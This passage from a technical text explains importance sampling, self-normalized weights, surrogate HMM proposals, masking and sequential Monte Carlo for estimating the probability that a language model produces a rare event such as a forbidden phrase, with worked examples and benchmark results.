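Reweighting can also be worse than leaving the surrogate's answer uncorrected. Suppose the surrogate gives the three continuations probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006. Then q(A) is 0.01, which is exactly right. But the surrogate has swapped the probabilities of the most and least likely continuations, so the chi-square divergence rises to 2.92. Reweighting now takes 292 samples to reach a 10% standard error, while the uncorrected answer has no error. The evaluator cannot know that the uncorrected answer is right without consulting the target model.

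What counts for reweighting is how well the surrogate ranks and spaces the continuations inside A. The overall KL divergence D gives only a weak guarantee about this. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

D = (divergence about membership in A) + θ × KL within A + (1 − θ) × KL outside A.

None of the terms is negative, so the divergence within A can be as large as D/θ. With D = 0.01 and θ = 0.0001, that is 100 nats, so a surrogate that fits ordinary text very closely can still be a poor proposal for a rare event. The chi-square divergence also tends to grow with the length of the continuation because mismatches compound from token to token.

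### When the automaton does not match the event exactly

Reweighting can also correct for an imperfect description of the event. With a nondeterministic automaton, the backward recursion returns an overcounted total T, the sum of q(x) × c(x), where c(x) is the number of accepting paths for x. Sampling with its table produces each text with probability q(x) × c(x)/T. Dividing p(x) by this probability gives the correct estimate:

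θ̂ = T × (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/(q(xᵢ) × c(xᵢ)).

Because "Alice Bob Bob Alice" has two accepting paths, the sampler draws it twice as often relative to other texts, and the formula corrects for this by halving its ratio. Dang and colleagues rely on reweighting for the same reason when they use a nondeterministic automaton for SQL. Counting the paths for a given text takes one pass through the automaton. An evaluator who wants θ can therefore use the smaller automaton without computing q(A), although this adds variance if the number of paths differs greatly between texts.

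If the event depends on a neural classifier, an evaluator may be able to find an automaton for a larger set B, such as all continuations that contain a word from a list. The evaluator then samples within B, replaces q(A) with q(B), and sets the weight to zero whenever the classifier judges the text harmless. This gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that a continuation is both in B and harmful. That probability is a lower bound on the full probability because it excludes harmful texts without any of the listed words. Xefteri and colleagues also allow graded scores. They multiply each weight by the probability that the sentence has the desired grammatical structure, so the average weight estimates the expected score under the language model.

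### Self-normalized weights

Evaluators may also want to know what the continuations in A are like. They might ask what share of the texts with a forbidden phrase also contain working instructions, or how long these texts are on average. Such a quantity is an average of some function f(x) over p(x | A). Since p(x | A) = p(x)/θ and θ is unknown, the evaluator divides by its estimate:

average of f ≈ Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of draw i.

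This is *self-normalized* importance sampling. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the factor q(A) can be dropped and the ratios p(x)/q(x) used as weights. The method is consistent, meaning that its result converges to the true value as N grows, but it is biased for finite N because it divides one random quantity by another.

The worked example shows the bias. Let f be 1 for the first continuation and 0 for the others, so its true average is 0.6. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the expected estimate is 0.4, the probability the surrogate gives the first continuation. With two draws the expected estimate is 0.493, and with 18 it is about 0.589.

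Hopton and colleagues analyse this kind of bias, since they estimate the probability of a word given the preceding words by dividing one importance sampling estimate by another. Their argument carries over directly. Let R be the self-normalized result and μ the true average. The product R × θ̂ is the numerator, (1/N) Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ), whose expected value is μθ. The covariance of R and θ̂ is therefore μθ − E[R] × θ, which gives

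E[R] − μ = −Cov(R, θ̂)/θ.

The absolute value of a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so the bias, measured in standard errors of R, is at most the relative standard error of θ̂. If an evaluator has enough samples to estimate θ to within 10%, the bias in any such average is at most a tenth of that average's standard error.

For functions with values between −1 and 1, *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) shows that the bias is at most 2(1 + χ²)/N and the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. For 18 draws in the example, the limit on the bias is 0.13, about twelve times the actual bias. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√N, so the bias soon becomes smaller than the standard error.

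Many applications of importance sampling have to use self-normalized weights. In Bayesian statistics, for instance, the target's probabilities are often known only up to a constant that is too hard to compute. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), plain importance sampling requires normalized probabilities for both the target and the proposal, while self-normalized importance sampling is biased but can have a smaller variance.

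Both distributions meet this requirement for estimating θ. A language model's next-token probabilities sum to 1 at every position, so the products p(x) sum to 1 over all continuations. This remains true with a temperature setting or a rule that discards unlikely tokens, as long as the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities at each step. The HMM's tables are also normalized, and q(A) is the normalizing constant for q(x | A).

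Self-normalized weights cannot estimate θ from samples drawn within A. Every draw is a hit, so the weighted share of hits is always 1. The absolute size of the weights carries the information about how probable A is, and dividing by their sum removes it.

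## How many samples are needed and what they cost

With N draws, the relative variance of the reweighted estimate is χ²/N, so 100 × χ² draws give a relative standard error of 10%. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because a few very unlikely continuations can account for nearly all of the variance.

Suppose one continuation holds 0.1% of the target model's probability within A, but only a billionth of the surrogate's. The surrogate divides the rest of its probability within A in the same proportions as the target model. The ratio p(x | A)/q(x | A) is then a million for this continuation and 0.999 for the others. The chi-square divergence is about 1,000, so a standard error of 10% takes 100,000 draws. Yet almost every draw gives 0.999 × θ, which is only 0.1% too low, because the variance comes from the one draw in a billion that gives a million times θ.

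### The exponential of the KL divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the KL divergence instead of the variance. For a rare event, the relevant divergence is the one between the two restricted distributions:

K = KL(p(x | A), q(x | A)) = E[log(p(x | A)/q(x | A))], with x drawn from p(x | A).

They prove that about e^K samples are necessary and sufficient if the log ratio usually stays close to its average, K. In the example above, K is 0.013, so e^K is about 1.01. Chan and colleagues cite this result for proposals that generate text.

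The reason is that the continuations that make up most of θ typically have a ratio near e^K, so the surrogate produces them about e^K times less often than the target model would within A. With far fewer than e^K draws, the sample probably contains none of them, and the estimate misses most of θ.

The theorem consists of two bounds. If N = e^(K+t) for some t ≥ 0, the average relative error satisfies

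E|θ̂/θ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ratio > K + t/2).

If N = e^(K−t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(θ̂ ≥ (1 − δ)θ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log ratio ≤ K − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The probabilities on the right are over continuations drawn from p(x | A). The second bound implies that an estimate from too few samples is usually too low, which makes a dangerous event look rarer than it is.

The first bound is too loose for choosing N. Reducing e^(−t/4) to 0.1 requires t = 9.2, which means 10,000 × e^K draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible constants.

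Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that over a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the relative error tends to zero if and only if the ratio p(x | A)/q(x | A), divided by N, tends to zero in probability for continuations drawn from p(x | A). In practice, N must be much larger than the ratio for nearly every continuation that the target model would write within A. K is only the average of the log ratio, so e^K is best treated as a minimum for N.

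The criteria can differ widely, as in one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, which amounts to 100 coin tosses with a 70% chance of heads under the target and 50% under the proposal. Here e^K is about 3,700, while the chi-square divergence is about 2.8 million, so a standard error of 10% requires 280 million draws. But 3,700 draws are too few, because there is only a 14% chance that they include even one sequence with 70 or more heads, and such sequences hold 55% of the target's probability. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, or a factor of 49 in the ratio itself. The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate lies somewhere between 3,700 and 280 million.

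Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues point out in *Importance Sampling* (2015) that 1 + χ² is always at least e^K, so the variance criterion never gives a smaller sample size than the criterion based on K. In some problems the variance is infinite while K is small. Beh and colleagues consider the probability that a normally distributed variable exceeds a high threshold, using the normal proposal with the smallest KL divergence. As the threshold rises, the divergence approaches 0.42 nats, so any growing number of samples is eventually enough, however rare the event, even though the weights have infinite variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) likewise notes that the average absolute error can be moderate when the mean squared error is infinite. For texts of limited length, the variance is finite as long as the surrogate can produce every continuation in A that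 the target model can, but it may still be extremely large.

### The effect of length

The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so e^K grows exponentially with length. The following table shows e^K for different average mismatches within A, in nats per token.

| Mismatch per token | 5 tokens | 30 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 10¹³ |
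| 0.7 | 33 | 1.3 billion | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

For 30 tokens, a mismatch of 0.1 nats per token needs about 20 samples, and a mismatch of 0.7 nats per token needs about 1.3 billion. The larger mismatch is plausible, since Chiu and Rush found a gap of this size between their HMM and a neural network on newspaper text.

The chi-square criterion behaves the same way. Agapiou and colleagues show that if the tokens are independent and equally mismatched, 1 + χ² for the whole text equals the value for one token raised to the power of the number of tokens. In the earlier example with three continuations, 1 + χ² was 1.175 and e^K was 1.09. If each of 30 independent tokens had the same mismatch, the values for the whole text would be 126 and 14.

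Small improvements in the surrogate can therefore greatly reduce e^K. The neural encoder of Yidou-Weng and colleagues lowered perplexity by 10–15%. If the same improvement held within A, it would reduce e^K for a 30-token continuation by a factor of 24 to 130. However, they measured perplexity on ordinary text, and the mismatch within a rare event may be quite different.

### Short and tightly constrained events

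K depends on how much the two models' distributions over continuations differ after conditioning on A. If A contains only one continuation, the conditional distributions are identical, and a single draw gives θ exactly. If A instead requires an eight-token phrase to begin within the first five tokens, at most four tokens before the phrase can vary.

The tokens after the phrase don't matter, because every continuation belongs to A once the phrase is complete. The evaluator can cut each draw at the end of the phrase's first occurrence and use the ratio p/q for the shortened text. The estimate remains unbiased, and its variance can't increase, because cutting replaces the full text's ratio with its average over all possible endings. At 0.7 nats per token, four free tokens give a K of 2.8 nats and an e^K of about 16, compared with 1.3 billion for 30 free tokens.

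This calculation assumes that the surrogate's error on the phrase cancels, which is true only if the error is the same whatever words come before. The error can vary, for instance, when the target model writes a forbidden phrase almost only after an opening such as "Sure, here is", but an HMM that retains little information about earlier words assigns the phrase about the same probability after any opening. If only one in 10,000 of the surrogate's draws within A has the right opening, K is at least about 9.2 nats, even though very few tokens are free.

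If the event depends on the entire continuation, such as a classifier's output on all 30 tokens, the text can't be cut short and mismatch builds up over the full length. Reweighting is therefore most promising for specific phrases that occur early, and least promising for long texts that could satisfy the definition in many ways.

### Comparing the errors of the three methods

The evaluator can report the surrogate's answer, reweight its samples or sample naively from the target model. The mean squared errors are:

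- **Surrogate alone:** (q(A) − θ)², regardless of N.
- **Reweighting:** θ²χ²/N.
- **Naive sampling:** θ(1 − θ)/N.

Let b = q(A)/θ − 1 be the surrogate's relative bias. Reweighting has a smaller error than the surrogate alone if

N > χ²/b².

In the example with three continuations, q(A) was half of θ and χ² was 0.175, so the threshold is 0.175/0.25 = 0.7 samples, and a single sample is already better than the uncorrected answer. If χ² is 2.92 and q(A) is off by only 10%, the threshold is 292 samples.

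Reweighting has a smaller error than naive sampling with the same number of draws if

χ² < (1 − θ)/θ.

The limit is 99 for θ = 0.01 and about a million for θ = 0.000001. So even a poor surrogate can be a better proposal than the target model if the event is rare enough.

The next table gives the root mean squared error as a percentage of θ, for θ = 0.0001, q(A) = 0.00005 and χ² = 20.

| Draws | Surrogate alone | Reweighting | Naive sampling |
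|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 141% | 3,162% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 1,118% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 14% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1.4% | 32% |

Reweighting overtakes the surrogate's answer after 80 draws, and naive sampling does so after about 40,000.

Mean squared error penalises underestimates lightly. If the surrogate's answer is a thousand times too small, b² is slightly less than 1, about the same as for an answer of zero. By this measure, the surrogate is better until N reaches χ², even though its answer has the wrong order of magnitude. An evaluator who cares about orders of magnitude should switch to reweighting earlier, provided N is well above e^K.

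Beh and colleagues show that naive sampling needs N to be much larger than 1/θ. The KL criterion gives the same requirement when the target model is its own proposal, because the KL divergence from p(x | A) to p is log(1/θ). By this criterion, reweighting needs fewer samples than naive sampling if K is less than log(1/θ). If θ is one in a million, that limit is 13.8 nats, or 0.46 nats per token over 30 tokens. They also calculate that drawing from the whole surrogate instead of within A would add log(1/q(A)) to the divergence, which is another 13.8 nats if q(A) is also one in a million.

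A lower minimum number of samples does not guarantee a smaller error at every sample size. In the example with the normal distribution, reweighting needs far fewer samples to start working than naive sampling does, but its weights, unlike those of naive sampling, have infinite variance. Beh and colleagues suggest that naive sampling may converge faster once it has enough samples to work.

### The cost of one draw

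The three methods also differ in how much computation they need. The language model generates 30 tokens one after another for a naive draw, but only scores a finished text in a single pass for a reweighted draw. Both take about the same amount of arithmetic in the language model, but the processor must read the model's parameters from memory at every step of generation and only once for scoring.

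Generating many texts at once reduces this advantage, because they share each reading of the parameters. Dang and colleagues measured 1.69 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an H100 graphics processor, with 16 texts per batch. To collect their distillation data, they used vLLM, a program for efficient large-batch generation, and produced two million samples in about two GPU-hours. That is about 3.6 milliseconds per text, roughly the time two tokens took in the first measurement. An evaluator should therefore compare reweighting with well-batched naive sampling, not with generating one text at a time.

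The HMM adds little computation to each draw. With 4,096 hidden states, computing q(x) takes about 17 million multiplications per token, while a language model with eight billion parameters takes roughly eight billion. Dang and colleagues also used a sparse HMM with 16,384 states, which needed only about two million operations per token.

Each new event also requires a one-time computation, the backward recursion. This takes less than a second for a short phrase but can take much longer for a complicated rule. Sun and Meel tested 500 instances of rules that tend to require large deterministic automata. Their approximate method took about 28 seconds per instance, including text generation. The exact method, Ctrl-G, completed fewer than half of the instances within the 256-second limit.

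### Spreading the cost of distillation

The evaluator first needs a surrogate. Dang and colleagues' training time ranged from 0.2 GPU-hours for an HMM with 1,024 states to 3 GPU-hours for one with 16,384. Including the two GPU-hours for sampling, the total is about 2 to 5 GPU-hours.

The same computation could be used for naive sampling instead. Two million draws from one prompt give a 10% error at θ = 0.00005, and five GPU-hours of sampling would give the same error at θ = 0.00002. Distillation is therefore a waste of effort for a single question about a more common event.

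Distilling a surrogate becomes worthwhile when the event is rarer or when the evaluator has many questions, each consisting of a prompt and an event. The following table assumes that naive sampling produces a million texts per GPU-hour, as in Dang and colleagues' work, and that distillation takes five GPU-hours. The actual rate depends on the model and text length. The last column excludes the compute used for reweighting.

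| θ | Naive draws for a 10% error | H100 time per question | Questions needed to recover the cost of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 36 seconds | 500 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 1 hour | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 10 million | 10 hours | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | 100 hours | 1 |

Suppose an evaluator wants to test one phrase on 1,000 prompts, with θ around 0.0001 for each. Naive sampling takes about 1,000 GPU-hours. If 1,000 reweighted draws per prompt are enough, and scoring a text takes no more GPU time than generating one, reweighting takes at most one GPU-hour, plus five for distillation. But if a mismatch of 0.7 nats per token raises the number of draws needed per prompt to 1.3 billion, each prompt takes up to 1,300 GPU-hours, which makes the surrogate useless as a proposal.

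The evaluator may also be able to estimate some probabilities directly from the distillation samples. If the samples come from the same mix of prompts that the evaluator wants to study, the fraction in which the event occurs is a naive estimate of its average probability over those prompts. It makes sense to calculate this fraction before reweighting anything.

After a small update to the target model or a change of temperature, the evaluator can keep the old surrogate and compute the weights with the new probabilities. The estimate remains unbiased if the coverage condition still holds, but it may need more samples.

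An evaluator must also decide how to divide effort between improving the surrogate and drawing samples. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2020) studied this trade-off for simplified versions of expensive numerical models in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*. A simplified model that only supplies a proposal can be less accurate than one meant to replace the original. Choosing the accuracy accordingly made their computations up to ten times faster.

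The same reasoning applies to the size of an HMM. Training the largest one in Dang and colleagues' range takes 2.8 GPU-hours more than training the smallest, which is enough time to score at least 2.8 million texts. Suppose the larger HMM lowers K by one nat and the number of draws needed is proportional to e^K, so it falls by 63%. For 1,000 questions with 5,000 draws each, this saves about 3.2 million draws, and scoring them would take slightly longer than the extra training. For 100 such questions, the smaller HMM is better.

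## Proposals that combine the language model with the surrogate

When the surrogate generates the samples, its mismatch with the target model builds up with every token, and long continuations soon need an impractical number of samples. Most tokens have little to do with the event, so the evaluator can avoid much of the mismatch by using the target model to propose each token and the surrogate only to steer the text towards the event.

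### The combined proposal and its weight

The steering relies on the surrogate's *lookahead*, its probability that the event will occur given the tokens so far:

hₜ = q(A | x₁ … xₜ) = Σ q(z | x₁ … xₜ) × βₜ(z, s), summed over every hidden state z.

Here s is the automaton's current state. The forward algorithm supplies the first factor and the backward table the second. The evaluator draws each token as GeLaTo and Ctrl-G do, from the target model's next-token probabilities multiplied by the lookahead and rescaled:

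r(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × hₜ / Zₜ.

The normaliser Zₜ sums the products over the whole vocabulary. After the last token, hₙ is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 otherwise, so every draw belongs to A.

Multiplying the n steps together gives the probability of the whole draw, r(x) = p(x) × (h₁ … hₙ) / (Z₁ … Zₙ). Dividing p(x) by r(x) leaves only normalisers and lookaheads. Since hₙ is 1, each remaining lookahead pairs up with the normaliser of the next step:

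weight = Z₁ × Π Zₜ / hₜ₋₁, with the product running over t = 2 … n.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of θ if the lookahead is positive wherever the target model can still reach A. The surrogate probability q(A) no longer appears in the formula.

Each ratio in the product compares two forecasts of the same event: hₜ₋₁, the surrogate's forecast before token t, and Zₜ, its forecast one token later, averaged using the target model's next-token probabilities. If the lookahead is perfect, meaning hₜ = p(A | x₁ … xₜ), the two forecasts are equal by the law of total probability. All the ratios are then 1 and Z₁ is θ, so every weight equals θ and a single draw gives the exact answer. Any variance in the weights therefore comes from errors in the lookahead. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, likewise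 note that step-by-step constrained generation samples exactly when the score of each partial text is its expected future score, but that this quantity is typically intractable.

In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model generates three bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, and the event is that exactly one bit is 1. The texts 001, 010 and 100 each have probability 0.125, so θ is 0.375. If a surrogate gives each bit a probability of 0.4 of being 1, its lookahead is 0.48 when the first bit is 0 and 0.36 when it is 1, so Z₁ = 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.42. For the text 001, multiplying Z₁ by the other two ratios gives a weight of 0.42 × (0.5/0.48) × (0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.547.

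The table compares this proposal with *masking*, which excludes tokens that make the event impossible and leaves the target model's relative probabilities for the other tokens unchanged. Masking amounts to setting the lookahead to 1 for every allowed token.

| Text | Share of draws, masking | Weight, masking | Share of draws, combined | Weight, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.547 |
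| 010 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.365 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.292 |

In every row, the share times the weight is 0.125, so both methods give 0.375 on average. The relative variance of one draw is 0.11 with masking and 0.07 with the combined proposal, compared with 1.67 for naive sampling. But the surrogate's own draws within A would have no variance, because the surrogate gives all three texts the same probability, 0.144.

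### Which lookahead errors matter

Let eₜ be the relative error of the lookahead, hₜ / p(A | x₁ … xₜ). Substituting this into the weight gives

weight/θ = Π (average of eₜ over the possible next tokens) / (eₜ for the token drawn), for t = 1 … n − 1.

The average uses the target model's next-token probabilities given that the event occurs, so an error that is the same for all candidate tokens cancels.

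This removes most of the extra draws that longer texts would otherwise need. Suppose that a short phrase has to come at the end of a 30-token text, and that the chance of reaching it hardly depends on the first 25 tokens. The lookahead is then nearly the same for all candidates, so those tokens are sampled almost exactly from the target model's own distribution. If the surrogate generated them instead, with a mismatch of 0.7 nats per token, they alone would multiply the number of draws needed by about 40 million.

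The combined proposal does not correct the surrogate's context-dependent errors. In the earlier example, a phrase appears almost only after "Sure, here is". When the HMM misses this connection, the combined proposal produces that opening about as rarely as the target model does. If one continuation in 10,000 starts this way, the evaluator still needs well over 10,000 draws.

The combined proposal can also place the event too early. Suppose the phrase is a single token, which the target model writes with a probability of one in a million at each of 30 positions, whatever came before. The surrogate gives it a tenth of that probability. This constant error would cancel within A if the surrogate wrote the samples, but it does not cancel in the combined proposal, because the lookahead is correctly 1 once the phrase has appeared but ten times too small before that. The proposal therefore favors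 writing the phrase early. About 60% of draws contain it within the first three tokens, although only 10% should. Only one draw in 636 million has it at the last position, when one in 30 should.

The resulting relative variance is about 790,000 per draw, compared with 33,000 for naive sampling. A thousand draws would typically miss the later positions and give an estimate of about half of θ. That is closer to θ than the surrogate's uncorrected answer, which is ten times too low. A thousand naive draws would almost certainly contain no hits. If the surrogate instead overestimates the phrase by a factor of ten, the relative variance is about 4.

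The evaluator can fix this by splitting A according to the position where the phrase first appears, estimating each part separately and adding up the results. Within each part, the surrogate's constant error affects all candidate tokens equally until the phrase is due, so it cancels. All the parts can use the same backward table. Alternatively, the evaluator can multiply the lookahead of every unfinished text by a constant, such as 10. The weight formula holds for any positive function in place of hₜ, as long as its final value is 1 inside A and 0 outside.

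### Generation without weights

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G do not weight the texts they draw from this proposal, so their samples follow r(x) instead of p(x | A). In the three-bit example, the string 100 would make up 43% of the texts, when the correct share is a third.

In the GeLaTo paper, Zhang and colleagues derive the method from an independence assumption. They assume that the HMM would closely match the language model if restricted to fluent text, and that, given the tokens so far, fluency is independent of whether the constraint will be met. The HMM's lookahead would then also be correct for the language model. They do not expect this to hold for a model fine-tuned to include the keywords listed in its prompt. For that case, they use a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities.

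Zhang and colleagues avoided sampling-based corrections in Ctrl-G because, they argue, such methods give no guarantee on the rate of convergence and often have high variance. That is a sensible reason to leave out the weights when the aim is to generate one good text. But an evaluator who wants θ needs the weights, because every draw from this proposal belongs to A, so unweighted draws give no estimate of how likely A is.

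Adding the weights takes almost no extra computation, because the sampler already computes Zₜ to rescale its probabilities, as well as the lookahead for the chosen token. The evaluator only has to record both numbers at each step. However, the texts must be random draws. For their keyword experiments, Yidou-Weng and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several high-scoring partial texts at each step, and then selected the best final text. Dividing by the proposal's probability does not correct for this kind of selection.

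### Masking one token at a time

An evaluator can also build a proposal from the target model and the event's definition, without a surrogate. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) does this for questions such as when a given token will next appear. At each step, the proposal restricts the model's next-token distribution to the permitted tokens and rescales it. The importance weight is the product, over all steps, of the permitted tokens' total probability before rescaling.

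To estimate the probability that a token first appears at position K, the proposal excludes the token from the first K − 1 positions and forces it at position K. The weight is the probability of avoiding the token at every earlier position, times its probability at position K. Each masked draw yields a probability, which usually varies less than the hit or miss from a naive draw.

In one experiment, Boyd and colleagues gave GPT-2 four openings, including "Once upon a", and estimated the probability that the sentence would end after a given number of tokens, up to 30. For the same amount of computation, masking had about a sixth of the variance of naive sampling. This was an early demonstration on a small model, and the event was fairly common, with probabilities around a few per cent. The gain may be much larger for a rare token, which naive sampling hardly ever produces, but only if the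 token's probability does not depend on equally rare contexts.

The same paper reports another sixfold difference, in a separate comparison of masked sampling with beam search. For events four tokens ahead in 100 passages of Wikipedia text, the median relative error was 13% with masked sampling and 82% with beam search, whose total is only a lower bound. The reference values came from much longer sampling runs.

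Masking works poorly if the event can happen at any time. If a phrase may appear anywhere within 30 tokens, masking forbids nothing until the last position where the phrase can start. The proposal therefore behaves like naive sampling almost to the end, then forces the phrase onto whatever text precedes it. Splitting the event by position solves this timing problem, and Boyd and colleagues build their more complicated queries from such parts. But the proposal still samples the text before the phrase without regard to what must follow. The Ctrl-G paper gives an example in which sentences must end in "in the park". A masking system attached these words to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced a sentence about a man and a woman walking. The target model gives the ending a tiny probability after most fragments and a much larger one after a few, so the weights vary widely.

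### Resampling partial texts

The ratios Zₜ / hₜ₋₁ become available while the texts are being written, so an evaluator can act on them before the texts are complete. *Sequential Monte Carlo* does this with a group of N partial texts, called particles. Loula and colleagues describe three steps, which repeat until all the texts are finished:

1. Extend each text by one token drawn from the proposal.
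2. Multiply its weight by the new ratio.
3. Draw N texts from the group with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each the group's average weight.

The last step, resampling, tends to duplicate promising texts and drop the others, so later computation goes to texts that matter more for the estimate. It also adds randomness, so Loula and colleagues resample only if the *effective sample size* (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares) falls below a threshold such as N/3.

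If resampling takes place at every step, the estimate of the event probability is a product of averages over the group:

θ̂ = Z₁ × (average of Z₂/h₁) × … × (average of Zₙ/hₙ₋₁).

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states that this kind of estimate is unbiased for the normalising constant, here θ. It is unbiased for any N because a text with twice the average weight receives two copies on average, each with the average weight, so its expected total weight stays the same.

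The final texts do not have the same guarantee. To treat them as samples from p(x | A), the evaluator divides each weight by the random total, which introduces the bias of self-normalized weights. The distribution of the texts approaches p(x | A) only as N grows. Many of the texts may also share a copied beginning, so N of them contain less information than N independent draws.

The weight update can itself be random. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that are too slow to check for every token in a vocabulary of 100,000. Its method draws tokens from the language model until one passes the check. The obvious estimate of the permitted tokens' total probability, one divided by the number of attempts, is biased. A second round of draws removes the bias. If the two rounds together produce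 n rejections, 1/(n + 1) is an unbiased estimate of that probability. With three rejections in the first round and four in the second, the estimate is 1/8. The paper also gives a faster version that never draws a rejected token twice. Independent unbiased estimates can replace the exact normalisers in a masked proposal without biasing θ̂, though they add variance.

How much resampling helps depends on the task. Loula and colleagues combined grammar masks with more expensive checks, such as running partially written code, and compared ten-particle runs with and without resampling. Resampling raised accuracy at translating descriptions into formal planning goals from 26% to 42%, but accuracy at writing database queries was 62% either way. In three of their four domains, resampling did at least as well with a tenth of the particles. The expensive checks provided useful information early, and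 resampling can help little when signs of an error appear only at the last token.

Resampling does not require a surrogate either. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by drawing every token from the original language model and periodically shifting the sampling budget towards prefixes that seem more likely to reach the event. This avoids distillation, but the method cannot steer the choice of the next token, so the model has to produce some promising prefixes without guidance.

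### The geometric mix and the lookahead potential

Dang and colleagues put the surrogate to both uses, proposing tokens and weighting partial texts. Their proposal, called P-GCD, is a geometric mix of the target model and the surrogate restricted to A:

r(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)^λ × q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, A)^(1−λ).

The exponent λ is tunable. At λ = 0, the surrogate generates the whole text, as in ordinary reweighting. Values closer to 1 give the target model more influence. The GeLaTo version of this formula swaps the exponents.

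Unlike the product of p and hₜ, the mix includes the surrogate's own next-token probabilities. If the surrogate were identical to the target model, the mix would reduce to p × hₜ^(1−λ), which steers too weakly to be a perfect proposal for any λ above 0. The simple formula with Zₜ and hₜ₋₁ does not apply to the mix, so the evaluator has to divide p by r at each step and multiply the results.

Resampling also requires a way to score unfinished texts. Dang and colleagues define a *potential*, p(x₁ … xₜ) × hₜ, and divide it by the proposal's probability for the same tokens to get the weight. Without hₜ, a text that had just been steered to an unlikely word, such as the first word of a forbidden phrase, would receive a low weight, and resampling would tend to remove it just as it approached the event. Multiplying by hₜ raises the weight of a text that has become more likely to reach the event.

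Chan and colleagues prove that, for any given potential, the next-token proposal that minimizes the variance of each weight update is proportional to the potential of the extended text. For this potential, that proposal is the plain product of p and hₜ. The update is then Zₜ / hₜ₋₁, whichever token the sampler draws. The proposal is optimal for one step at a time, so the timing problem, which builds up over many steps, can still occur.

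### Results on three benchmarks

Dang and colleagues compared P-GCD with two kinds of masking. Locally constrained decoding (LCD) excludes a token if no valid text of any length could follow, so it may open brackets that it has no room to close. Globally constrained decoding (GCD) excludes a token if no valid text could follow within the remaining length. It uses a backward recursion like the surrogate's, but with yes-or-no values instead of probabilities.

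The first benchmark, xLAM, consists of requests that a model must answer by calling the right function with the right arguments. The following table gives the percentage of 1,000 such requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in JSON, a standard data format.

| Particles | LCD | P-GCD, 1,024 hidden states | P-GCD, 16,384 hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
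| 4 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| 8 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.5 | 71.6 |

With one particle, the large HMM makes almost no difference. Both versions of P-GCD overtake LCD from two particles on and end up nearly two percentage points ahead. One reason is that even with 16 particles, only 95.4% of LCD's outputs satisfied the JSON constraint, compared with 100% for GCD and P-GCD. Extra particles largely make up for a weaker surrogate, shrinking the gap between the two HMMs from 1.1 points to 0.1. These differences are modest. An accuracy measured on 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 1.4 points, although testing all methods on the same requests makes the comparison more precise.

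The second benchmark, Spider, asks for database queries in SQL. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. The percentages for 500 examples were:

| Particles | LCD | GCD | P-GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With one particle, P-GCD was the worst of the three, 3.6 points behind LCD. Resampling has no effect on a single particle, so this result reflects the uncorrected proposal, including any errors in the HMM and the multiple counting of paths in the nondeterministic SQL automaton. With four particles, P-GCD was the best, which suggests that the weights corrected much of the distortion. But with eight particles, P-GCD was only 0.1 points ahead of GCD, which needs no HMM.

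On the third benchmark, CommonGen, GPT-2 large had to write a sentence containing three to five given concepts. The researchers used the lookahead potential together with the P-GCD proposal. They measured quality by overlap with reference sentences, averaged over the weighted particles. Quality improved with fewer particles than under LCD.

None of these scores measures the error of an estimated event probability. Whether a function call or SQL query is correct has little to do with θ, so a sampler can raise accuracy while its estimate of θ is far off. Valid outputs were probably not very rare either. On xLAM, the researchers used rejection sampling from the language model as their reference, which is practical only if valid outputs are reasonably common. The experiments show that weighting and a surrogate can bring samples closer to the intended distribution with few particles, but not how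 many draws it would take to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

### The cost of lookahead at every token

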